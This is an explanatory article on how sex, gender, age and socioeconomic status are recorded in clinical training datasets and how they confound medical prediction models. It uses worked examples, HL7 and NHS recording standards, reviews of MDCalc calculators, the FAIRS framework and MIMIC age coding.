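# Sex, gender, age and socioeconomic status as confounded variables in clinical training datasets

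## What it means for a patient characteristic to be confounded

Medical prediction models use a patient's records, test results or scans to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or to suffer a later event, such as death or a return to hospital. Developers build them from clinical training datasets, which pair patient data with labels, the recorded answers that the model learns to predict. Many of these datasets also include patient characteristics, usually age and a field for sex or gender, and some add insurance, income, education or place of residence.

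Sex, gender, age and socioeconomic status affect a person's health, but they also affect whether the person reaches a doctor, which tests the doctor orders and what the doctor writes down. An association in the data between one of these characteristics and a diagnosis may therefore have little to do with disease. People loosely call a characteristic confounded when the data alone do not show where its association with the label comes from. This usage covers at least three problems that need different remedies.

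### Datasets, labels and fitting

Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, list four origins of health data: the delivery of care, health surveillance such as screening programmes, research, and other sources such as wearable devices. The origin affects who is in the data and what staff recorded about them. Hospital records are a by-product of treating patients. Cohort studies follow a chosen group of people over time. Clinical trials admit only patients who meet set criteria, so their mix of patients differs from that in ordinary care, though trial forms may require details that a busy clinic leaves blank.

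Image archives are usually built from hospital records. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes two of the most used: MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, and CheXpert, with 224,316 from Stanford. A program labelled these images by searching the written reports for mentions of disease; radiologists did not label them one by one. The program makes mistakes. In one case it labelled an X-ray "pneumonia" when the report had found no sign of pneumonia.

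Common labels include death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, length of stay and diagnosis. Deaths are fairly hard to record incorrectly. *Bias in medical AI* points out that a diagnosis reflects a single clinician's judgement, yet training treats it as the truth.

Fitting a model means adjusting its numerical weights until the mismatch between its outputs and the labels, summed over all patients, stops shrinking. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the estimated risk is 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)), where the x's are the patient's recorded values and the b's are the weights. Neural networks have millions of weights and take whole images as input, but they are fitted the same way. Any input that reduces the mismatch gets a nonzero weight, whether or not it helps cause the disease.

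A confounded characteristic can still be useful when the only goal is prediction. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because smokers have them. Cleaning the fingers would not treat the gums, but a model can use the stains for prediction as long as stained fingers and smoking go together.

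### Three problems under one word

Sometimes one field mixes several things. Sex is a set of bodily characteristics (chromosomes, gonads, hormones, anatomy), while gender is a person's identity and the social roles and treatment that go with being a woman, a man or neither. Datasets often have a single field for both. If a model gives women a lower score for heart attack, the reason could be hormones or doctors' readiness to attribute women's chest pain to something else, and a field that records only F or M can't be used to separate the two effects.

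Other characteristics are distinct but correlated. In the United States, age largely determines who has public insurance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* reports that Medicare, a public programme, covers most adults aged 65 and over. In the chest X-ray data used in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), patients aged 60 or older contributed 81% of the images from people with Medicare, compared with 32% of those from the privately insured and 28% of those from people with Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

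Researchers often use insurance type as a proxy for socioeconomic status, that is, a recorded variable that stands in for one that wasn't measured. Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, found it among the indicators of socioeconomic status in the studies they reviewed. Medicaid coverage does indicate something about a patient's income, but Medicare coverage mostly indicates that the patient is old. A dataset that merges the two programmes into one "public" category groups many pensioners, rich and poor, with younger people on low incomes, which makes it harder to use the category to study poverty.

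A characteristic can also be linked to the label for reasons other than the disease. A patient who was never tested has no diagnosis on record, so a label that appears to record health may instead record undertesting. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. Similarly, if a developer uses the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care, people who cannot get to a doctor look healthy. Label bias occurs when a label is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another.

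### Confounders and causal paths

In epidemiology, where the word comes from, confounding has a narrower meaning. In a hypothetical example from Bashir and colleagues, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealth and education explain the association, because wealthier and more educated people tend to own more books and can more easily afford dentists. Socioeconomic status is the confounder, a variable related to both the exposure (bookshelves) and the outcome (gum disease) that creates or distorts the association between them. *Causal Diagrams* gives the traditional test, which requires a confounder to be associated with the exposure, to be associated with the outcome among people without the exposure, and not to lie on the causal pathway from exposure to outcome.

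The last condition excludes mediators. For instance, socioeconomic status affects gum health partly through ability to pay for dental care, so an analyst who holds ability to pay constant removes part of the effect under study. Even the full test sometimes fails, so epidemiologists now prefer to work from a diagram that shows the assumed causes as arrows.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, do this for medical images, and most of their scheme carries over to written records. It begins with a disease that nobody observes directly. The disease changes the body, and the changes show up in the scan. Someone, or some program, then produces a label. A patient characteristic can act on any of these stages:

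- It can change how common the disease is. Alzheimer's disease becomes more frequent with age.
- It can change how the disease looks. Breast cancer presents differently in men and women because the density of the tissue differs. Place of residence can have the same kind of effect for a worse reason, when doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later in the course of the disease.
- It can change the label given to the same scan. Doctors weigh a patient's age when they decide between osteoporosis and similar conditions. A labelling program that copes better with reports in English than in Spanish would also produce different labels for similar patients, for no medical reason.

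They argue that the harmless and harmful versions of each path leave the same pattern in the data, so the data cannot show which one occurred.

The way people are selected into a dataset can also create an association between things that have no causal link. If a hospital admits old people with mild pneumonia as a precaution but young people only when they are very ill, its young inpatients will tend to have more severe disease than its old ones, even though being young doesn't make pneumonia worse. Admission is a collider, meaning a common effect of two causes, here age and severity. Restricting the data to one value of a collider creates an association between its causes.

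It is debatable whether the first arrow should start at the characteristic. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses diagrams in which an unobserved factor, distributed differently between groups, affects the patient's features or outcome. Group membership is not a direct cause of anything in these diagrams. A direct arrow seems natural enough for age, but the paper's version is better for insurance, because poor housing or missed treatment harms the patient and insurance status is only correlated with these.

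### Age and insurance: a worked example

Take 1,000 patients with public insurance, 800 of them old, and 1,000 with private insurance, 200 of them old. The risk of some disease is 30% in the old and 10% in the young, whatever their insurance.

| | Public insurance | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 240 of 800 have the disease (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Young | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
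| All | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

Publicly insured patients appear to have nearly twice the risk, but the gap disappears within each age group. The overall gap equals the difference in risk between old and young patients multiplied by the difference in the share of old patients between the insurance groups: (0.30 − 0.10) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12. If either difference were zero, age would not confound the comparison.

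In this example, insurance adds nothing to the predictions of a model that also receives age. A model that receives only insurance will predict a 26% risk for every publicly insured patient, which is right on average but wrong for each patient, since their actual risks are either 30% or 10%. If the model is then used at a clinic where four in five publicly insured patients are young people on Medicaid and the rest are old, it will still predict 26%, although the true rate is 14%. Real data can show a similar pattern. In the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, differences between insurance groups in how well the models ranked patients were no longer statistically significant within age bands.

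Comparing patients of the same age does not correct inaccurate labels. If, with the numbers above, doctors recognise every case among the privately insured but only three in four among the publicly insured, the records will show the disease in 19.5% of publicly insured patients and 14% of privately insured patients. The publicly insured still look sicker overall, but within each age group they look healthier, with rates of 22.5% against 30% among the old and 7.5% against 10% among the young. A model fitted to both age and insurance will learn to predict a lower risk for publicly insured patients than for privately insured patients of the same age, and so will repeat the missed diagnoses. An analyst who saw only these records could not tell whether the gap within each age group came from missed cases or from better health.

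### Legitimate predictors and shortcuts

An association between age or sex and a label is not in itself a fault. Breast cancer is more common in women, and male-pattern baldness in men. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, warn that removing such information from a model may make it worse for patients. Similarly, ignoring a patient's age when assessing memory loss would not make a doctor fairer.

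A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Rafferty and Rajan mention pacemakers, which can serve as a proxy for chronic heart disease on an X-ray, and text markers printed on the image. Other shortcuts are less obvious. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) found that the height and width of the original images in a public archive of skin photographs were associated with whether the lesion was malignant, probably because image size indicates the camera or the clinic. In their collection of clinical notes, the hospital department was more informative than sex about two of the three labels, though the two overlap because every patient in obstetrics and gynaecology was female.

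Sex and age are difficult because each can be both a legitimate predictor and a shortcut in the same model. A model can reasonably start from a lower risk of breast cancer in men, but it has taken a shortcut if it relies on sex so heavily that it misses a visible tumour in a man. Brown and colleagues therefore treat a characteristic's influence as the sum of two parts, and count as a shortcut the part that makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving it overall. They leave the user to decide how much improvement is considerable. Jones and colleagues instead ask whether the path from the characteristic to the label would still exist if the model were used in a setting free of the bias. For example, age would still raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but a region's habit of late referral would be gone. Both tests require knowledge that is not in the dataset,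 and the second also requires a moral judgement.

It is also not enough to show that a model's internal representation contains the patient's age. Brown and colleagues found that models trained to detect disease on chest X-rays had learned information about patients' age, but the amount of this information poorly predicted how unequally the models performed.

### Measuring a model's errors

Most models output a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off above which the model flags a patient for further care. A shared threshold is one cut-off applied to all groups. Choosing the cut-off is a medical decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 10% threshold for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations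 for each necessary one.

The table below takes the 2,000 patients of the worked example, with their correct labels, and supposes that a model has scored them.

| | With the disease | Of these, flagged | Without the disease | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 | 270 | 700 | 280 |
| Young | 100 | 60 | 900 | 90 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. At this threshold it is 90% (270 of 300) among old patients and 60% among young patients, so the model misses 40% of the young patients who have the condition. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, which is 40% among old patients and 10% among young patients.

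The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every score by 100 would not change the AUROC. The two age groups in the table can have the same AUROC. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, it is about 0.86 in both, and the groups differ only in that old people's scores are about one standard deviation higher.

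Lotfinia and colleagues conclude from this that a group with a lower AUROC needs a better model, while a group that differs only in its error rates may need only a different threshold. A well-fitted model can also have unequal error rates. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a disease is more common in one group than in another, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in the two.

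An AUROC calculated over all patients together can overstate how well a model performs. In the table it is about 0.88, higher than in either age group, because ranking old people above young ones raises it. Insurance has no bearing on the disease in this example, but ranking patients by insurance alone would give an AUROC of 0.59 across the 2,000 patients and exactly 0.5 within each age group.

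## How sex and gender are recorded

The sex field in a medical dataset usually begins as an administrative entry, seldom made by a clinician. When a patient registers, a clerk copies the value from an identity card, an insurance record or a referral letter, or the patient ticks a box on a form. Hospitals in England can also fetch it from the Personal Demographics Service (PDS), the national database of patients' names, addresses and NHS numbers. Years later, a developer receives a column of Ms and Fs, often with no note of where they came from. The safest name for such a column is "recorded sex", meaning whatever value the field contains.

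### From the registration desk to the dataset

A sex or gender field may record any of several things, and *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) describes the main ones for developers of medical models. Sex assigned at birth is the classification a newborn is given, usually based on their genitals. Legal sex is the entry on an official document. A transgender person, whose gender identity differs from their sex assigned at birth, may have a passport and a birth certificate that list different sexes. Administrative gender is the value a hospital uses for purposes such as billing, wherever that value came from. Gender identity is a person's own understanding of their gender, so only that person can supply it.

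A single field called "sex" can hold sex assigned at birth for one patient and gender identity for another. Albert and Delano point out that before hospitals had a separate place for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed their recorded sex so that doctors would be more likely to treat them with respect. The number who did so could depend on local rules about changing names. An F at one hospital therefore may not mean quite the same thing as an F at another, or at the same hospital ten years earlier.

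For most patients these values agree, so a dataset that mixes them will contain few wrong entries. The errors fall mainly on transgender and intersex patients (intersex people have sex characteristics that don't fit the usual definitions of male or female), who are too few to affect an average. Even a correct F covers a lot of variation. For example, women have much less oestrogen after the menopause than before it, but they are recorded as F in both cases.

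More detail disappears when someone extracts the data. HL7, the organisation whose message formats many hospitals use to exchange records, allows four values for administrative gender in its current format: male, female, other and unknown. An analyst who wants two categories has to drop patients with other values or treat those values as missing. The column's description may also change. The documentation of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC-CXR images, describes its "gender" column as the patient's genotypical sex, although hospitals don't test patients' chromosomes at registration.

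### Ways to record more than one letter

The two-step question asks separately for sex assigned at birth and current gender. It identifies transgender men and women who would tick "male" or "female" on a single question with the options "male", "female" and "transgender". However, anyone who sees both answers can infer that a patient is transgender, so some patients will decline to answer.

Recording both sex and gender still doesn't tell a doctor which organs a patient has. A screening programme that invites everyone marked F for a cervical smear will include women who have had the cervix removed and miss transgender men marked M who still have one. An organ inventory lists each patient's organs, so the programme could use it to invite everyone with a cervix.

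HL7 has also added the sex parameter for clinical use, which applies to a particular purpose, such as one laboratory test or scan. The sender uses it to indicate whether the recipient should apply female-typical settings or reference ranges, male-typical ones, or others that the sender specifies. The value can also be unknown. A clinician should base the choice on evidence such as hormone tests or the organ inventory. One patient can have several values at once. For example, if a transgender woman's haemoglobin has fallen during hormone treatment and she still has a prostate, the female-typical range may suit her blood count, and male-typical settings may suit a scan of her pelvis.

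| Item | What it records | Who or what supplies it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | Classification of the newborn | Birth record, or the patient | Later surgery, hormone treatment, menopause |
| Legal sex | Entry on an official document | Passport, birth certificate, driving licence | Disagreement between documents |
| Administrative gender | Value used for billing and similar purposes | Earlier records, clerk or patient | Which of the other items it came from |
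| Gender identity | How the person understands their gender | The patient | Anatomy and hormones |
| Organ inventory | Organs the patient has now | Patient and clinician | Hormone levels |
| Sex parameter for clinical use | Which ranges or settings to apply for one purpose | Clinician, from tests and history | Everything outside that purpose |

HL7 has separate fields for gender identity and for the sex or gender printed on documents, so a hospital can record both even when they differ. A developer working from old records will rarely find both filled in.

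### Three errors in studies that use the field

Albert and Delano name three mistakes that researchers make with the sex field. One of them, sex confusion, is failing to establish what the field means in a particular dataset. None of the machine learning studies of health records that they found discussed how staff had collected the data on sex or what the values meant.

Sex obsession is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the variable that matters for almost any question. One cited example is a score that heart researchers built to measure gender in patients with early coronary disease. They used recorded sex as the outcome when building the score, so it measures how closely a person's social characteristics resemble those of the men or women in the sample. It also treats everyone in the sample as neither transgender nor intersex.

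Sex/gender slippage is the use of one word for the other when the data contain only one of them. A 2017 study of suicide attempts reported "gender" as a significant predictor. It used records from Vanderbilt, a medical centre in Tennessee that did not begin collecting gender identity until that year, so the variable was probably recorded sex. This matters because transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, and a model with only M and F cannot account for that. In a Spanish study of COVID-19, the researchers apparently took sex from the demographic field, then attributed differences between patients partly to ovarian hormones and partly to women's childcare duties, which are a matter of gender.

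Several teams have built models to find patients who should be offered pre-exposure prophylaxis, a medicine that lowers the risk of HIV infection. In a 2019 model by Marcus and colleagues, recorded male sex was among the six most predictive features, and the model identified no cases among patients recorded as female. There were too few new diagnoses among transgender patients to calculate sensitivity by gender identity. The model's developers suggested that a version for females might suit transgender women best, but some transgender women are recorded as male, so that version would not be used for them. An earlier model, which used data from Fenway Health, a Boston organisation specialising in LGBTQ care, did not include a binary sex variable.

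*Sex Trouble* relies on selected examples, so it can't show how common each mistake is. Its modest practical advice is that researchers should find out who filled in the field, report it, and use hormone status or an organ inventory instead of sex where the record has them. Albert and Delano want the strictest checks on models that act without a clinician, because no doctor who knows the patient is there to overrule a wrong assumption.

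### What a wrong entry does

The consequences depend on where the field enters the calculation. Doctors often choose drug doses with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 if the patient is female.

For a 70-year-old who weighs 64 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the estimated creatinine clearance is 52 ml per minute if the record says M and 44 if it says F. The US label for rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, recommends 20 mg a day for patients with an irregular heartbeat if the estimate is above 50, and 15 mg if it is 50 or below. If a clerk entered a woman with these values as M, she would get a third more than intended, which raises her risk of bleeding.

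The 0.85 accounts for women's lower average muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine. Newer formulas also adjust for sex. Those described in Harvard Medical School's *A better way to measure kidney function* combine a patient's age and sex with creatinine or cystatin C, a protein in the blood. The male and female versions may both be inaccurate for a transgender patient who has taken hormones for years. The comment *Considerations of sex as a binary variable in clinical algorithms* (2024) warns that such inaccurate assumptions about physiology and hormones can cause bias.

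A reference range, the band of results that a laboratory treats as normal, can differ by sex. The World Health Organization defines anaemia as haemoglobin below 13 g/dL in men and below 12 g/dL in women who aren't pregnant. A man with a result of 12.5 g/dL has mild anaemia, but the laboratory's software won't flag it if his record lists him as female. If a developer uses these flags as labels, the same error affects both an input (recorded sex) and the label (no anaemia). Because the two agree, a consistency check wouldn't detect the error.

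A wrong sex entry affects risk scores less predictably. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes and other conditions, and one point for being female. A 68-year-old woman with no other risk factors scores 2, or 1 if her record has an M. European guidelines from 2020 recommended that doctors consider anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, from a score of 1 in men and 2 in women. The higher cut-off for women cancelled the extra point, so she would have received the same recommendation with either letter. If the cut-off were 2 for everyone, however, an M would put her below the score at which doctors consider anticoagulants. The same would happen if the software calculated her score from an M in one field and chose the cut-off from an F in another.

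### Calculators on MDCalc

Millions of clinicians use MDCalc, a website of medical calculators such as CHA2DS2-VASc. Two teams published reviews of it in 2026. Most of its calculators are far simpler than a neural network, but they show what happens to a sex variable between the patient data researchers used to derive a tool and the form a doctor fills in.

Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, screened 821 tools in May 2025 and found 84 with a sex or gender input. The input was labelled "sex" in 69 tools and "gender" in 15, and all 84 offered two options. They counted a tool as conflating sex and gender if its label didn't match its options. Sixteen tools had this mismatch. All 15 labelled "gender" offered "male" and "female", and one labelled "sex" offered "man" and "woman".

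They also looked up the studies the tools came from. Of the 70 tools whose source study explicitly reported sex or gender, 55 used values from health records, 13 used patients' own answers, and two did not specify. Eighteen of the 70 studies had mismatched labels. Nine tools had mismatched labels both on the website and in the source study. CHA2DS2-VASc had a mismatch only in the study, which called the variable gender, while MDCalc calls the same variable sex.

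The figure of 16 is based only on wording, and a mismatched form may still collect the right answer because many people use "male" and "female" for gender too. The count also leaves out tools that ask for "sex: male or female" based on old records in which nobody knows what the field meant. This is probably the more common problem, since 55 of 70 source studies used records. Deb and colleagues did not test whether any of this changed a tool's output or a patient's care, but they rated 28 of the 84 tools as having high potential clinical impact and 43 as medium.

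Davis, Danielsen and colleagues, including Albert and Delano, reviewed 602 tools on the same site in *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties* (2026) and found 112 with a gender or sex input. Fewer than half of the 112 included any text justifying the input, and developers had updated only five since first building them.

| | Deb and colleagues | Davis and colleagues |
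|---|---|---|
| Tools reviewed | 821 | 602 |
| With a sex or gender input | 84 (10.2%) | 112 (18.6%) |
| Main question | Do label, options and source match? | What does the input do, and why is it there? |

Davis and colleagues probably counted 28 more tools because they used a broader definition. A shorter list of tools could explain their higher percentage, but not their higher count. Deb and colleagues looked for an input labelled "sex" or "gender", or one with options such as male and female. Davis and colleagues counted tools that add or subtract points for sex, and also tools that use sex to interpret another input, such as a laboratory value that is high for a woman but normal for a man. A reviewer looking only for a labelled box could miss some of the second kind. The site also changes over time, so the two teams may have seen different tools.

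By either count, a minority of tools use sex. Not stating why a tool uses sex is a more serious problem than the mismatched labels, because nobody can then tell which item in the earlier table a doctor should enter for a transgender patient.

### Relabelled columns in US federal data

Even when a field's origin is clear at publication, later edits can obscure it. In 2022, the US Department of Veterans Affairs released a dataset on veterans' use of health care with a column called "gender". On 5 March 2025, someone renamed the column "sex" and changed the dataset's title and description to match. The change log was still empty on 1 May. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, a letter to The Lancet, found similar changes in other public health datasets, including one on stroke deaths from 2015 to 2017.

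Freilich's study compared datasets available between January and March 2025 with archived copies, according to The Journalist's Resource, which interviewed Freilich. *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (Mather, 2025) relayed the study's counts to other users of federal data. Agencies had substantially altered 114 of 232 datasets, and in 106 of these they had replaced "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 had a note of the change. In 89, the alteration affected how the data were classified, for example in a column header, and in the other 25 it affected only descriptions.

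The agencies gave no explanation. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that the agencies were complying with an executive order that President Trump issued on his first day in office, which set a national policy of recognising two sexes. Euronews (2025) reported that it was unclear whether any agency had changed the numbers or only the labels.

Changing only the labels would still do damage. As Freilich and Kesselheim note, some people respond differently to a survey depending on whether it asks for their sex or their gender. If respondents had answered a question about gender, the new header would misdescribe their answers. If the old header was imprecise, as it often is in administrative data, the new one might be more accurate. Without a log of the change, a researcher who downloads the file today can't tell which happened, and two teams with copies from different months may believe they have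 different variables. Researchers checking where a field came from therefore also have to check the version of the file.

### What the rules require, and what people want them to require

According to Deb and colleagues, federally funded health centres in the US have had to report patients' sexual orientation and gender identity since 2016, and in 2018 the government required certified record systems to be able to store both. The 2018 requirement didn't oblige clinics to ask patients for this information, and practice varied. In 2025, after the executive order, the federal office that sets the certification criteria issued version 3.1 of its core list of health data, USCDI, without gender identity. The order directs federal agencies, so hospitals can still record gender identity, but national data will probably contain less of it.

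For years, people in the UK have disputed the meaning of "gender" in NHS records. According to the campaign group Sex Matters, a 2009 NHS design standard already called the term too ambiguous to be safe and defined "sex" and "current gender" separately. In March 2025, an independent review led by the sociologist Alice Sullivan warned against conflating sex with gender identity. The Nottingham Post's *Data on biological sex 'key for patient safety'* (2025) reported that Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, promised to act on it.

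The NHS's *Core Information Standard* (2026) lists the data that health and care services in England should be able to share. The April 2026 version removed the items "Gender" and "Sex" and made "Sex at birth (observed)" mandatory. Administrative gender remains as a read-only copy of the value in the Personal Demographics Service (PDS) until NHS England replaces it. Systems must also have places for gender identity and pronouns.

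Guidance to the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, updated in July 2026, defines sex at birth as what clinicians observed when they examined the newborn. If no record from birth exists and an examination isn't possible, the patient or a representative can state it. Staff should record gender identity only if the patient has one and wants it in the record, and a clinician considers it appropriate. Future developers will therefore find sex at birth nearly always filled in and gender identity mostly blank. The blanks will be hard to interpret because each could mean that the patient is not transgender, that nobody asked, or that the patient preferred not to answer.

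The new mandatory field could also repeat the old mistake of recording gender as sex. The guidance names the PDS as the source for demographic data, but the established item there is administrative gender. If a hospital copied that item into "Sex at birth (observed)", the values would be correct for most patients but wrong for those the change concerns.

Supporters of a separate, compulsory record of biological sex cite patient safety and reliable statistics. Sex Matters says that doctors and pharmacists need accurate information on sex to treat people safely. The Christian Institute's *NHS embeds biological sex in core data* reports campaigners' view that prioritising gender identity makes research statistics unreliable, and quotes Sullivan welcoming the new rule. Their strongest argument for datasets is that a variable with one definition, filled in for nearly everyone, is easier to analyse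 than one whose meaning varies by patient. A record of biological sex is less helpful for anything that changes after birth, such as hormone levels.

TransActual, which campaigns for transgender people, objects in *NHS England is quietly changing how it records patient data* (2026) that the change puts sex at birth ahead of gender and other medically relevant data. It predicts worse care, because many transgender people already avoid doctors after bad experiences. It also complains that nobody consulted the patients affected, whereas NHS England removed the old items "following consultation", according to its release notes. These accounts can both be true if the consultation did not reach those patients. If more transgender people do avoid doctors, they will be missing from the data altogether, and a more precise field can't correct for that.

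Others want records to include both sex and gender identity. A minister answering a question on the Sullivan review (Parallel Parliament, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*) said that the two are not always the same and that patients need the NHS to record both accurately. The minister also reported an immediate halt to changes of NHS number for under-18s. Patients who changed their recorded gender could get a new number, which can split one person's history in two when researchers link records by number.

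The main objection to recording both sex at birth and gender identity is the risk of disclosure. The NHS's safety log now lists as a hazard that showing the two together may reveal that a patient is transgender and cause psychological harm. A research dataset with both columns carries the same risk, even with names removed. But a group without a category can't appear in a table of results. *Between Statistical Invisibility and Surveillance* (León-Giraldo, Salamanca and Quevedo, 2026) describes how categories in health records and AI training data affect which health needs become visible.

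Albert and Delano would rather record the trait that matters for the question, such as a cervix, a testosterone level or a pregnancy. HL7's sex parameter follows the same idea. This is the most accurate approach for an individual test, and it also helps patients who are neither transgender nor intersex, such as women after a hysterectomy. But the data mostly don't exist. Deb and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, say hormone exposure or anatomy would first have to be recorded routinely and in a standard way, and shown to improve predictions. Clinics are also more likely to measure hormones in patients with a hormonal complaint, so whether a measurement exists would itself be related to the diagnosis.

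These proposals conflict less than campaigners suggest. A record can hold an observed sex at birth, an optional gender identity and specific traits where they matter, as long as nobody copies one field into another. The disagreement is over which fields should be compulsory and who may see them together. For training models, keeping the fields separate is better than choosing any one of them, because developers can combine separate columns later if they need to but can't split a column that was recorded as one.

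### Deciding whether a model should use sex

A clear field still leaves open whether a model should use it. Katherine Goodman, Diane Hoffmann and two colleagues proposed a framework for this decision, FAIRS, in the New England Journal of Medicine in January 2025. It grew out of a practical case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, men were more likely than women to go into hospital and to die, and an epidemiologist asked Hoffmann, a law professor, whether Maryland could legally use an algorithm that favoured men when it rationed a scarce treatment. In Maryland Carey Law's *The Use of Sex in Clinical Decision-Making*, Hoffmann sets out the framework as three questions:

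1. Is sex necessary to achieve the purpose? Kotz (2025), in *Experts Propose New Framework for Evaluating Sex in Clinical Algorithms*, explains this as whether the tool would be less accurate without it.
2. If so, why does sex help to predict the outcome? The reason may be biology, or it may be unconscious bias in care, stereotypes or the underrepresentation of one sex in past research.
3. If the reason isn't biology, would using the tool penalise the sex that was already at a disadvantage? If it would, sex should not be an input to a tool that compels a decision. A tool that only prompts a conversation about risk is more acceptable.

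In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology dropped the point for female sex from the CHA2DS2-VASc stroke risk score. Deb and colleagues explain that being female mainly modifies the effect of other risk factors and does not raise the risk of stroke independently.

A model that gives women lower scores for heart attack, partly because doctors missed the condition more often in women than in men, illustrates the other two questions. Including sex improves the model's accuracy against those doctors' diagnoses, so it passes the first question, but the lower scores partly reflect biased care and would penalise women. Under FAIRS, the hospital should not let such a model decide automatically who gets further tests. If women instead had worse recorded outcomes because they received treatment late, a model might give them higher scores, which would lead to earlier treatment. The cause would again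 be bias, but FAIRS would allow the use of sex because it would not penalise women.

The second question matters most and is the hardest to answer. Goodman told Kotz that including sex in an algorithm reveals little about why risk differs between men and women. An M/F column doesn't record the reason either. Albert and Delano would add that biological and social causes are often inseparable, because the way people live and are treated also changes their bodies. FAIRS classifies mixed cases by whether the cause is primarily biological, so two reasonable committees could disagree about the same tool. Hoffmann hopes that doctors will reach a consensus that courts and regulators can use. US law on discrimination in health care applies to these tools, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the legality of the COVID-19 algorithm would depend partly on whether a court attributed men's higher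 risk to biology alone or also to social factors.

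## How age, socioeconomic status and place of residence are recorded

Hospitals calculate a patient's age from the date of birth, so the age field is less ambiguous than the sex field. Age becomes less precise later, when someone removes identifying details from the record. Socioeconomic status is harder to determine because few hospitals ask about it, so researchers have to infer it from an insurance record or an address. Place of residence also usually comes from the address, so researchers often derive both variables from the same entry.

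### Privacy rules and the oldest patients

The US health privacy rule stops applying to patient data once the data no longer identify anyone. The official online text, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives hospitals two ways to meet this standard. An expert can certify that the risk of identifying a patient is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include every part of a date except the year, and all ages over 89, though the hospital may group those patients as "90 or older". This is top-coding, the statisticians' term for replacing every value above a limit with a single value.

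Cutting dates down to the year would make many records useless, since predicting infection, for example, requires knowing whether a fever came before or after an operation. Date shifting avoids this. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024, *MIMIC-IV*) moved all of a patient's dates in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, by the same random number of days, into the years 2100 to 2200. Two measurements taken four hours apart stay four hours apart. According to the MIMIC documentation, the shift in MIMIC-III also kept the time of day, the day of the week and the season.

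MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a different amount, so two people admitted in "2130" may have been in hospital years apart. For each patient, it therefore gives one shifted year as a reference and the three-year range that contains the real year. In an example from the MIMIC documentation, a patient is 60 in the shifted year 2153 and the range is 2008 to 2010, so an admission in "2154" took place between 2009 and 2011.

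Database builders record the ages of the oldest patients in at least three ways. In MIMIC-III, according to the MIMIC documentation, they set these patients' dates of birth exactly 300 years before the first admission. In MIMIC-IV, everyone over 89 in the reference year is listed as 91. A contributor to the forum of OHDSI, a research network with a shared format for health records, described a third method in *ETL Process for persons over age 89*. Each year the software moves the patient's birth date forward by a year, so the recorded age stays at 89. A woman of 93 could appear as 300, 91 or 89, depending on the dataset.

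Ages over 89 that are coded as 300 distort results most when nobody notices them. If 95 of 100 patients have an average age of 63 and the other five, all over 89, have an average age of 93, the true mean is 64.5. Coding those five as 300 raises it to 74.9. An analyst who notices the 300s may delete them as errors, which removes the oldest patients from the study.

Coding the oldest patients as 91 hardly changes the mean age, but it introduces errors into their ages at later admissions. Researchers calculate these ages by adding the years that have passed since the reference year. If a man was 97 in that year, MIMIC-IV gives his age as 91, so his calculated age at an admission three years later is 94 instead of 100. A check for implausible values won't catch this error because 94 is a plausible age.

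### Missing and impossible ages

Cruder errors occur when ages are entered. Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues (2023), in *Prevention is better than cure*, checked the 15,000 training images of VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of chest X-rays used in a public competition. The age, which should have been in each image file's header, was missing or unreadable in 68% of the files. Many others had an age of 0 or one far above 100, such as 238. Only 25% had an age between 1 and 99, and these included 107 images of children, whom the makers of the dataset had meant to exclude.

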